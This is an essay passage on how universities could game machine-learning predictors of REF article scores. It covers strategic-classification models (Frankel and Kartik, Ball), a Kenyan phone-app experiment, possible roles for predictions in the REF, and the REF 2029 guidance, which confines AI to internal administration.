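The comparison also does not show how much accuracy a model would lose without author counts, since all three sets included them. Researchers can change all nine inputs, including the number of pages and the readability of the abstract, so removing every input they can change would leave none. A funding body also could not keep only the input that is hardest to game. Thelwall and colleagues describe an analysis of 149,670 outputs from the 2014 REF, in which government statisticians compared panel scores with 17 indicators and found that no single indicator was good enough to judge individual articles reliably in any field.

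Dropping an input also discards any information it carries about quality. In *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), a revised account of their Kenyan experiment, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight point out that this approach treats every input as either effortless or impossible to change, when most are somewhere in between. They simulated a model without the most easily changed phone habits. It was harder to game, but sometimes lost so much useful information that its predictions got worse. Keeping only inputs that affect quality can have the same drawback, and it also requires knowing which inputs those are.

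### Giving an input less weight

Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a compromise in which the assessor keeps an input but relies on it less than its correlation with quality would justify. They write the value that the assessor sees as:

x = η + mβγ

- x is the observed value of the input, such as an article's citation score.
- η is the value it would have had without gaming, which is what the assessor wants to know.
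- β is the weight that the assessor gives to x.
- γ is the person's gaming ability, or how strongly they respond to a given reward.
- m is how strongly people respond in general. It is higher if the input is easy to change or the stakes are high.

The predicted score is βx plus a constant, where x is the input and β is its weight. Nobody games an input with zero weight, and gaming grows in proportion to the weight. The assessor can subtract any inflation that everyone shares, so the damage comes from differences in γ, which measures how strongly each person's gaming responds to the weight.

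Suppose that m is 1, and that η and γ are unrelated and each have a variance of 1. If the assessor sets the constant to cancel the average inflation, the expected squared error is:

error = (β − 1)² + β⁴

The first term grows as the assessor gives too little weight to real differences between articles. The second is the noise that gaming adds.

| How the assessor chooses the weight | β | Error |
|---|---|---|
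| Ignores the input | 0 | 1.00 |
| Uses the weight that was right before anyone gamed it | 1 | 1.00 |
| Retrains the model until the weight settles | 0.682 | 0.318 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.590 | 0.289 |

An assessor who takes no account of gaming does no better here than one who gives every article the average score.

### Why retraining is not enough

Each time the assessor retrains the model in this example, the new weight is 1/(1 + β²), where β is the previous weight. Starting from 1, the weight moves to 0.50, 0.80, 0.61 and 0.73, and settles at 0.682, where it is exactly right for the data that people produce in response to it.

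The assessor could still do better, because retraining takes the existing amount of gaming as given and ignores that a lower weight would have led to less of it. Frankel and Kartik separate error from missing information, which no weight could recover, from error from using the available information badly. At a weight of 0.682, all of the error (0.318) comes from missing information. Lowering the weight to 0.590 reduces gaming, which cuts this part to 0.258, but adds 0.031 of error from not making full use of the data.

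The assessor would be tempted to break this commitment. Once people have responded to a weight of 0.590, their data would justify a weight of about 0.74. The assessor could switch to it after the deadline, when authors can no longer change their articles, and reduce that year's error from 0.289 to 0.258. But if researchers came to expect a weight of 0.74, they would game more and the error would rise to 0.370. A funding body would therefore need a way to bind itself, such as publishing the weight before researchers write their articles.

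Publishing the rule in advance would be difficult with the Wolverhampton predictor, because the rule would not exist until panels had scored some of the articles. A funding body could publish a rule earlier if it trained the model on the previous exercise. However, Thelwall and colleagues found that predictions were less accurate for articles from a different year than the training data, and that accuracy fell further as the gap widened.

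The funding body could instead promise only to limit the influence of certain inputs. Decision trees do not have a single weight for each input that could be reduced, so the body would need another kind of limit, such as capping the author count at ten. This cap would do little to discourage gift authorship, because small teams probably gain most from an extra name.

The best weight in Frankel and Kartik's model depends on mσ_γ/σ_η, where σ_γ measures how much gaming ability varies between people and σ_η measures how much articles really differ. As this ratio rises, the retrained weight and the best committed weight both fall towards zero. If gaming ability is unrelated to η, the committed weight is always above about 79% of the retrained weight. Retraining can therefore make most of the adjustment, as in the example, where it reduces the error from 1.00 to 0.318.

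But retraining may take too long. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated it with their Kenyan estimates, accuracy approached its best level after about four rounds and then got worse. For one of the two characteristics they tried to predict, accuracy ended up lower than before any retraining. For the REF, four rounds would take about three decades.

Giving an input less weight is not always right. If weaker researchers game more than stronger ones, gaming makes the two groups' articles look more alike, and when gaming is mild the best weight can be above 1. Frankel and Kartik also assume that changing the input has no value in itself. A funder that wanted more collaboration might choose a weight above 0.590 on author counts to encourage it, while one that worried about wasted effort would choose a lower weight.

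The assessor also needs enough influence to change people's behaviour. Frankel and Kartik give the example of college admissions, where a single college among many can do little to discourage test preparation by relying less on test scores. A funding body has more power because its rule covers a whole country. But citations also help researchers get jobs and promotions, so reducing their weight in the REF would remove only part of the reason to game them.

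### Dividing weight between several inputs

*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends this approach to several inputs. Each input would be an imperfect guide to quality even without gaming, and people differ in how easily they can change each one. A person raises input j by b_jδ_j, where b_j is the input's weight and δ_j is the person's ability to change it.

One of Ball's examples has two inputs, A and B, which are equally informative before gaming. The ability to game B varies twice as much between people as the ability to game A. If quality has a variance of 1, solving Ball's equations gives these results:

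| Rule | Weight on A | Weight on B | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights that were right before gaming | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.395 |
| Retraining until the weights settle | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.377 |
| Commitment to a formula for the score | 0.350 | 0.273 | 0.376 |
| Commitment to a formula for the final decision | 0.332 | 0.262 | 0.375 |

The error would be 0.333 if nobody gamed either input. All three rules that respond to gaming move weight away from B, because differences in gaming ability make B noisier.

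The third rule applies when one organisation calculates the score and another decides how to use it. To discourage gaming, the scorer gives B less weight than the data justify. But if the score were too cautious overall, the decision-maker would adjust for that. The scorer therefore gives A slightly more weight than the data justify, so that the score is right on average.

This works only if the decision-maker cannot see the separate inputs. Anyone who could see them would want weights of about 0.335 and 0.289, which would bring back some of the incentive to game B. In the REF, a technical team might calculate the scores and give them to a panel, but panel members could still see the author list and journal on each article.

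Commitment makes little difference in this example because neither input is accurate enough to justify much weight. This gives some support to the view that using many inputs discourages gaming, since each may then have little effect on the score. However, Ball assumes that people must game each input separately. Adding one eminent co-author from abroad can change four of the REF predictor's inputs at once, so several small weights could still add up to a large reward.

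Björkegren and colleagues' own model gives an input less weight if changing it makes another input easier to change. The model would therefore be better suited to author lists, if someone could measure these connections between inputs.

### A field test with mobile phones

Their method predicts how people will game a rule and trains the model on the predicted behaviour. It chooses the constant α and the weights β that minimise the average of:

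(y − α − β′(x + C⁻¹β))²

Here y is the true value, x is the person's usual behaviour, and C describes how hard each behaviour is to change. Multiplying by β′ weights each behaviour and adds up the results. Ordinary training uses x alone. The extra term, C⁻¹β, is the expected gaming, which is larger for behaviours that have more weight or are easier to change.

To test the method, the team built a phone app that imitated those that lenders in Kenya use to assess borrowers. The experiment had four stages:

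1. The app recorded how people normally used their phones, with no reward for changing their behaviour.
2. The team paid participants to change one behaviour at a time. For example, some earned 12 shillings for each incoming call, up to 250 shillings. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours.
3. The team trained a standard model and one that anticipated gaming.
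4. Participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The team randomly varied which model made the guess and whether participants could see its rule.

The standard model for income subtracted 0.395 cents for each text a person sent and added 0.625 cents for each call they made. The adjusted model changed the weight on texts much more, to −0.107, because texts were easier to manipulate than calls. Its weight on calls was 0.542. The team then compared the payments each model made with the payments that people's true incomes would have justified:

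| Condition | Typical error, standard model | Typical error, adjusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Normal phone use, with no reward | $3.574 | $3.583 |
| Reward offered, rule hidden | $3.549 | $3.525 |
| Reward offered, rule shown | $3.675 | $3.484 |

The adjusted model was very slightly worse than the standard one when people had no reason to game it, and 5% better when they knew the rule. With the rule shown, its advantage was 4% for income and intelligence together, and 12% across all the characteristics the team tried to predict. Showing people the rule made the standard models 17% less accurate on average and the adjusted ones 6% less accurate. The 2020 version of the study by Björkegren and colleagues had put these losses at 23% and 8%.

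The experiment is encouraging, but its results are imprecise. When participants were shown the rule, the comparison for income used only 90 weekly observations for the standard model and 74 for the adjusted one. Phone use also predicted income and intelligence poorly, explaining about 3% of the variation in either. The experiment measured only gaming, since making more calls does not raise someone's income, whereas some responses to a research predictor could improve the research.

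Using the method in research assessment would require estimating how hard each input is to change. Repeating the Kenyan procedure would mean paying randomly chosen researchers to add authors or cite their friends, which no funding body could reasonably do.

A funding body could ask experts instead. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Respondents generally overestimated how easy the behaviours were to change, and their estimates correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, a model based on these estimates still did much better than the standard one for one characteristic and about the same for the other.

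Prices may also indicate how hard a measure is to fake. The team cites a survey of online forums in which 1,000 Instagram likes cost $6 and 1,000 Twitter retweets cost $25, which suggests that retweets are harder to fake. The prices of citations and places on author lists could be used in the same way, though they would not reflect unpaid favours between colleagues.

Rough estimates may be enough to prevent the worst errors. In a simulation the team designed to make ordinary training fail, the standard model had a squared error of 3,961 after people gamed it. The adjusted model's error was 1.9 with the correct costs and 10.8 when the team doubled the costs and ignored the connections between inputs.

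The models in the experiment were linear, but the best REF predictors used decision trees. Björkegren and colleagues show how to adapt the method to a single tree. Before adding a threshold, the algorithm predicts who would change their inputs to cross it, and checks whether the threshold would still separate good cases from bad ones. In an invented example with two inputs, an ordinary tree classified 18% of people correctly after they gamed it, while the adjusted tree classified everyone correctly. The adjusted tree succeeded partly because the people it was meant to select found one input easier to change, so gaming helped to identify them. Gaming of author lists would not help in this way if connections, rather than research quality, made it easier to recruit eminent co-authors.

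### Adding randomness

A funding body could also make the benefit of gaming uncertain, for instance by randomly varying the weight on author counts from one article to the next. Ball shows that this does not help if people care only about their average score and that average is a linear function of the inputs. They respond to the average weight, so they game as much as before, and the random variation adds further errors.

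Randomness could discourage people who dislike risk from gaming the model. An author whose promotion depends on one article might not recruit a guest author who has only a small chance of making a difference. A university that submits hundreds of articles faces less risk, because good and bad luck would mostly cancel out. Drawing one set of random weights for the whole exercise would increase the university's risk, but it would also make every department's funding depend partly on luck.

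The argument for randomness is stronger when a decision has a sharp cut-off. Frankel and Kartik cite work by Braverman and Garg, who argue that random decisions can improve accuracy and reduce the effort people spend on gaming when there are only two possible outcomes. Suppose a model predicts scores on a continuous scale and awards 4* to articles that reach 3.5. A 4* article is worth £30,000 more than a 3* one. Raising an article's prediction from 3.48 to 3.52 would earn the university £30,000, while an equal rise from 3.20 to 3.24 would earn nothing.

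Now suppose an article's chance of 4* rises steadily from zero at a prediction of 3.0 to 100% at 4.0. Raising either article's prediction by 0.04 would be worth £1,200 on average. If the increase cost £2,000, the university would no longer game the borderline article. But if it cost £300, the university would have a reason to game every article between 3.0 and 4.0, including those that were previously too far from the cut-off to be worth gaming.

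A funding body could create the same average incentive without a lottery by paying in proportion to the prediction. An article with a predicted score of 3.4 would earn 40% of the extra £30,000, instead of having a 40% chance of earning all of it. Articles with the same predicted score would then earn the same amount, which would be much easier to defend to authors than a lottery.

### Secret rules and the right to check a score

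Ball explains why keeping the rule secret can help or backfire. If secrecy makes every researcher respond less to the rule, the assessor's data will improve. But if some researchers guess the rule and others do not, secrecy may increase the differences in gaming that make an input misleading.

In Frankel and Kartik's model, gaming adds noise in proportion to (mσ_γ)², where m is the general response and σ_γ is the variation in gaming ability. If secrecy halved the general response but doubled the variation, the assessor would gain nothing. This could happen if large universities hired analysts to work out the rule while small ones relied on rumours.

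The harm from secrecy can also depend on how many starting points could lead to the same inputs. If authors can add up to three names to a paper, one that lists six authors might have started with three, four, five or six. Shao and colleagues prove that hiding the rule can, in some cases, multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by the number of possible starting points, which here is four.

In Kenya, secrecy worked fairly well for a short time. Participants who could not see the rule did not change their phone use significantly. On average they made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what the income model rewarded. But they had little time to learn. Björkegren and colleagues mention a fraudster who studied a lender's loan decisions for several months using 30 SIM cards, worked out its rule, and took $30,000 in one day. Universities would find it harder to work out a rule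 used in the REF, which does not publish scores for individual articles, but they would have years between exercises to look for patterns in their overall results.

Secrecy also makes it harder for researchers to find out whether a score was fair. A department might want to check whether the model had missed some of its citations or marked down its research methods. Thelwall and colleagues describe transparency as a protection against mistakes and deliberate bias. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation similarly requires organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems.

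The REF does not let anyone challenge a score, so keeping the model secret would not remove an existing right of appeal. But Thelwall and colleagues suggest that researchers might object more to a hidden algorithm than to experts' hidden reasoning, because they may trust experts more to avoid bias and mistakes.

Publishing the model after each exercise would let researchers check past results, but it would also help them predict the next rule. Even when published, a model with 1,000 inputs and at least 100 trees would still be hard to understand. Thelwall and colleagues note that the most powerful kinds of AI are opaque, so a funding body that wanted researchers to understand how the model makes its predictions might have to accept less accurate ones.

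Designing a model to account for gaming could make it less risky to publish the rule. In Kenya, the adjusted models for income and intelligence were about as accurate when participants could see the rule as when they could not. The same might be true of a research predictor, but only if the funding body had reasonable estimates of how easily universities could change each input.

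## Rules for using predictions in an assessment

A funding body can weaken the incentive to game a predictor without changing the model, by limiting what the predictions are used to decide. This lowers p in the formula for a university's expected gain, where p is the chance that the model rather than a panel scores an article. Inviting an eminent guest author may be worthwhile if the model scores half of all articles, but not if it scores one in forty.

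### Five roles for one model

Thelwall and colleagues considered five ways for the REF to use their predictor. For four of them, they rated how strongly it would encourage researchers to choose highly cited topics and journals, join large, successful teams and perhaps adopt prestigious methods:

| Role of the model | Articles it would score | Accuracy on those articles | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
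| Score a fixed share of articles | 12,639 (9.3%) | 65–72% | Moderate |
| Score only the articles it can predict confidently | 2,879 (2.1%) | 85% | Mild |
| Score the articles left after active learning | 3,688 (2.7%) | 85% | Mild |
| Advise panels | None | Varies by subject | Mild |
| Pilot test, with no effect on scores | None | – | Not rated |

Under a fixed-share rule, panels in eight of the more predictable Units would read every article from the latest two years and a random half of the older ones. The model would score the rest. At 65–72% accuracy, it would give roughly 3,500 to 4,400 articles a different score than the panel would have.

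The confident-only approach starts with the same reading. The model then estimates how likely each prediction is to be correct, and panels read the uncertain cases in a second round. A typical confident 4* prediction might be for a highly cited randomised trial by a large international team in a leading journal.

Active learning is a more careful way to choose which articles people read. A panel scores a tenth of the articles, the model trains on them, and the panel then reads the tenth that are hardest for the model to predict. The cycle continues until the model can score the remaining articles with about 85% accuracy. This covers 28% more articles than the confident-only approach, but the panel might need as many as nine rounds. About 550 of the 3,688 articles would still get a different score from the panel's. In the worst case, these differences would change an institution's overall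 result by 14%, or by 2.6% for larger submissions.

As advisers, the predictions could help panels to check finished scores, replace a third reader, or settle disputes that remained near the end.

The roles for predictions that save the most time also create the strongest incentive to game them. At the team's rough figure of £160,000 for each percentage point of articles, a fixed share would save about £1.5 million per exercise and active learning about £430,000, before subtracting perhaps £200,000 in administrative costs. Thelwall and colleagues write that the fixed share would only break even, but that doesn't seem to follow from their figures. Using predictions as advice would save little or no time.

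### Would scoring few articles be enough?

Thelwall and colleagues argued that universities would have no sensible reason to chase the model's inputs if it affected only a small minority of articles. Active learning would cover about 2.5% of the articles supplied to the team, or 2.7% after allowing for duplicates, but coverage would vary widely by subject. Among the older articles eligible for prediction, it would cover 30% in Chemistry, 20% in Clinical Medicine, 10% in five other Units and none in the remaining 27.

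In the earlier invented example, adding a well-cited guest author cost £300. If the model scored the article, the guest raised its chance of moving from 3* to 4*, a step worth £30,000, by four percentage points. The university's gain depends on the share of articles that the model scores:

| Share scored by the model | Expected benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (older articles under a fixed share) | £600 | £300 |
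| 30% (Chemistry, active learning) | £360 | £60 |
| 20% (Clinical Medicine, active learning) | £240 | −£60 |
| 10% (five other Units, active learning) | £120 | −£180 |
| 2.5% (average for all Units) | £30 | −£270 |

Adding a guest author benefits a department when the model scores more than a quarter of articles, so a chemistry department would have a small incentive to game the predictor, which the average does not show. The incentive would disappear for articles from the last two years of the period, because panels would read all of them.

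Using the model to score only a small share of articles also deters expensive gaming much more than cheap gaming. If the model scores 2.5% of articles and rewriting an abstract costs £5, the rewrite pays off if it raises the chance of a 4* score by 0.67 percentage points.

These sums assume that gaming doesn't affect which articles the model scores, but it could under active learning or the confident-only approach. Suppose a funding body accepts any prediction with an estimated probability of at least 85%. The model estimates an article's chance of 4* at 80%, so a panel member reads it and awards 3*. If a guest author and a few arranged citations had raised the estimate to 86%, nobody would have read the article and it would have received 4*. If a guest author could do this for one 3* article in 50, the average benefit would be £600, the same as when the model scores a random half of the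 articles.

Nobody has measured how many articles are close enough to a grade boundary for one more author to change their predicted score. Sending uncertain cases to readers offers some protection, because an article that the model finds hard to place between 3* and 4* would usually remain uncertain after gaining one more author. But this protection would shrink as models improved. A more accurate model could score more articles confidently, which would give universities more reason to game it. A funding body could cap the share of articles the model scores in every Unit, but it would lose some of the time saved.

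Panels could also save time without a model by reading a random half of the articles and counting each score twice. Thelwall and colleagues found that, in the most predictable Units, this would change large institutions' results more than using predictions would. However, it would give nobody a reason to change a predictor's inputs, and it would preserve the reward for better research, because an improved article would be half as likely to be read but would count double if it was. In the earlier example, an extra experiment was worth £4,500 to the university when panels read everything. With random reading it would be worth the same on average, compared with £3,000 when a model scored half of the articles.

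### What panel members expected

Thelwall and colleagues discussed their results with panel members in online focus groups, mostly in May and June 2022. Two participants preferred active learning, one wanted no AI, and the rest favoured some form of advice.

Panel chairs particularly disliked the approaches with several rounds of reading. Matching articles to readers with the right expertise takes a long time, and members need their full allocation at the start to plan their summer. Participants also thought 85% accuracy was too low. One panel whose members had agreed surprisingly often suggested that 90% or even 95% might be necessary.

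Some participants doubted that giving predictions a minor role would prevent gaming, because people might act on even "the mildest signals". They worried about needless international co-authors, the selection of articles with very long author lists, and authors citing themselves because citations count. Senior managers already take a good journal or a high citation count as reassurance that an article is good enough.

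These were opinions from a small group, but panel members know how universities prepare for the REF. Other evidence is mixed. Baccini and colleagues found no unusual rise in self-citation in the UK, one of the eleven countries they studied, even though some REF panels could consult citation counts. This supports the view that a minor role produces little gaming. But UK business academics changed where they published when the Academic Journal Guide changed its ratings, although the guide has no official role in the REF.

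The difference may be that many business schools used the guide to decide whom to hire and promote. If universities used predicted scores in the same way, limiting the model's role in the REF would not remove the incentive.

One controversial suggestion from the focus groups was to give universities the system to help them choose outputs. This would save them time but also let them see which changes to an article raised its predicted score.

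### Hiding predictions until most scores are in

If panels were to receive predictions as advice, Thelwall and colleagues wanted the REF to hide the predictions from a panel until three conditions held. The panel must have scored at least half of the articles, its members must have compared their standards enough for those scores to be close to final, and it must be near the end of its work, dealing with the remaining difficult cases.

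The delay would stop a prediction from shaping a reader's first impression. A reader who knows that the model gives an article a 90% chance of 4* may skim it or look for reasons to agree. The delay would also protect the model's training data. The model learns from the panel's scores, so if its earlier predictions had swayed those scores, it would partly be learning from its own predictions.

The delay would give authors and universities less reason to change their behaviour, but only because it would leave fewer scores open to influence. They choose co-authors and journals years before a panel meets, and they would know that its members would eventually see the predictions. Suppose a panel consulted predictions for a tenth of its articles, and the predictions decided the score in a quarter of those cases. Predictions would then decide 2.5% of scores, and the £300 guest author would bring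 an expected benefit of £30.

But the articles still in dispute at the end could be especially valuable. If two readers cannot agree whether an article deserves 3* or 4*, a favourable prediction could be worth £30,000. Panels might also use predictions to find anomalies in scores they had already given. An article with inflated inputs could then get a second reading when an equally good article would not.

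Thelwall and colleagues suggested that if the model replaced one reader, the remaining reader might decide how long to spend on an article based on the model's confidence. This would save time but weaken the protection against gaming, because an article with impressive inputs would receive less scrutiny than one with ordinary inputs.

One panel chair objected that holding borderline cases until the predictions were available would create significant extra work for the panel. Another concern was fairness, since panels would score some articles with a prediction and others without.

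### Principles for using indicators

Two sets of principles from 2015 provide a standard for judging these proposals. *The Metric Tide*, an independent review of metrics in UK research assessment led by James Wilsdon, sets out five: robustness, humility, transparency, diversity and reflexivity. Humility means using numbers to support expert judgement rather than replace it. Reflexivity means anticipating how an indicator will affect the research system, and updating the indicator in response. The ten principles of the Leiden Manifesto, by Diana Hicks and colleagues, similarly include recognising the effects of indicators and revising them regularly.

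Thelwall and colleagues judged their own proposals against both sets. They considered reflexivity a substantial issue, especially if the model scored a fixed share of articles. They expected the other roles to have few effects on the wider system, but acknowledged that research quality is hard to assess and that universities might be tempted to use the model's inputs as a simpler substitute.

They also accepted that replacing panel scores would break the Leiden principle that numbers should support expert assessment. They thought this reasonable if assessors could measure the model's error rate and researchers accepted that rate. But the rate would be measured on old articles, and gaming could raise it afterwards. A funding body would need panels to keep reading a random sample of the articles the model had scored, to check whether its predictions were becoming too generous.

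Retraining the model for every exercise would partly meet the Leiden principle of regular revision. The principle that researchers should be able to check the data and analysis would be harder to meet, because researchers would probably never learn which of their articles the model had scored or what the scores were.

Thelwall and colleagues also warned that AI scoring could disadvantage disabled academics. A visually impaired researcher might write shorter articles, and someone with communication difficulties might prefer to work alone. A model that rewarded length or collaboration could give both lower scores. The team suggested letting disabled academics opt out of AI scoring. A wider right to opt out would be risky, because universities could choose whichever method they expected to give each article a higher score.

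### Why the team advised against adoption

Thelwall and colleagues thought that advising panels was the best role for the predictions among those that would affect scores. They could help settle difficult cases, provide a second opinion on interdisciplinary work and reveal possible mistakes. But the team recommended against even this use because it judged that including journal information and "gameable AI inputs is unhealthy for academia".

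Their objection is about how the system would change people's research, as well as how accurate its scores are. A researcher who chose a safer topic to suit a leading journal would have lost something even if the panel later ignored the prediction.

This harm might be mild, but the benefits of using predictions as advice were also small. Advice would add administrative work and save almost no panel time, so the case against it does not depend on widespread gaming. A fixed share would save more time, but the errors were too large and the incentive to game predictions was stronger.

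The team recommended pilot testing at the next REF instead, with a model trained on new scores. A 60% increase in 4* journal articles between the 2014 and 2021 exercises, along with changes in publishing, suggested that the old model might not work reliably. The University of Wolverhampton also lists the project literature review's recommendation to record how often panel members' scores agree before the members compare them. This would give future models a better human benchmark than the weak estimate of 86%.

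A pilot could measure accuracy well, but it would reveal little about gaming, since nobody gains from influencing a prediction that doesn't affect decisions. To learn about gaming, a funding body would have to use predictions in some real decisions, or at least convince universities that it soon would.

### What REF 2029 allows

The REF 2029 (2025) guidance, which became final on 11 November 2026, defines the next exercise as "a process of expert review". Universities must submit their work by 24 November 2028, and panels will assess it during 2029. Outputs will count for 55% of the overall result, down from 60% in 2021, so a higher score for an article will raise the overall result slightly less than before.

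According to *Final REF 2029 guidance arrives* (Roberts, 2026), panels may use AI only for internal administration, so predictions may not influence quality scores, even as advice. Roberts reports that the two main panels for the sciences and one sub-panel in the social sciences will still use citation data, in different ways, while the arts and humanities will not. Some researchers will therefore still have a mild incentive to raise their citation counts. UKRI's commitment to DORA still applies to journal metrics.

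Catriona Firth of Research England told Times Higher Education that too much money was at stake to experiment with AI in the REF. She also ruled out untested changes for the following exercise, and said that making such tools socially acceptable was a large challenge. Greater accuracy might not make them acceptable, because some panel members in the 2022 focus groups objected in principle to scoring an article without analysing its content.

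In Italy, where metrics had determined many scores directly, an expert group cited by Thelwall and colleagues recommended dropping journal impact factors because it found them insufficiently transparent and thought their field adjustments did not suit Italian research. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA), a mainly European group of universities, funders and other research organisations, asks its members to rely primarily on peer review and to abandon inappropriate uses of journal metrics. This allows a model that supports reviewers, but not one that scores articles mainly from their journals and citations.

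### Universities' own use of AI

The restriction on panels does not stop universities from using AI to predict which of their articles will do well. The University of Bristol's *REF-AI project*, funded by Research England, published a study of this in December 2025. Research Information's *Scepticism over increased use of AI in research assessment* reports that some universities were already using generative AI to assess research quality, despite "widespread scepticism" among academics and other staff. HEPI's *Generative AI and the REF*, a commentary from Jisc, which provides digital services to universities, adds that most of this use happened quietly.

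Using a model to choose articles does not change an input, so it is not gaming in that sense, though one headline about the study accused universities of using AI to "game" the funding system. It will help a university in 2029 only if the model can predict what human readers will think. Language models that score articles do this moderately well in the sciences and poorly in much of the humanities, so a university that trusted one too much could leave out its best work.

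Universities will also have more freedom to choose which outputs to submit. Under the REF 2029 rules, last updated in January 2026, staff no longer have to contribute at least one output each. A department can also submit work by people who have left, if they were employed there when they did the research or when it came out. The REF team expects no more than five outputs to depend on any one person's employment, and a department that exceeds this must explain why. A larger pool makes careful selection more valuable and an inexpensive way to sort articles more tempting.

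If a university uses a model to select articles, and promotion depends partly on having articles selected, researchers would have a new incentive to write for that model, even though no REF panel will use one. The model might score every article, so p could be far higher than in any role that Thelwall and colleagues considered. Researchers might also know which model their university uses and be able to test different abstracts on it before publication.

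REF 2029 requires every university to have a code of practice with fair and transparent procedures for selecting outputs, and staff can complain if they believe the university has not followed it. A code could require colleagues to read every article seriously considered for submission and to use the model's predictions only to find articles they might have underrated. A low prediction would then never exclude good work by itself, but the university would lose most of the time savings that made the model attractive.
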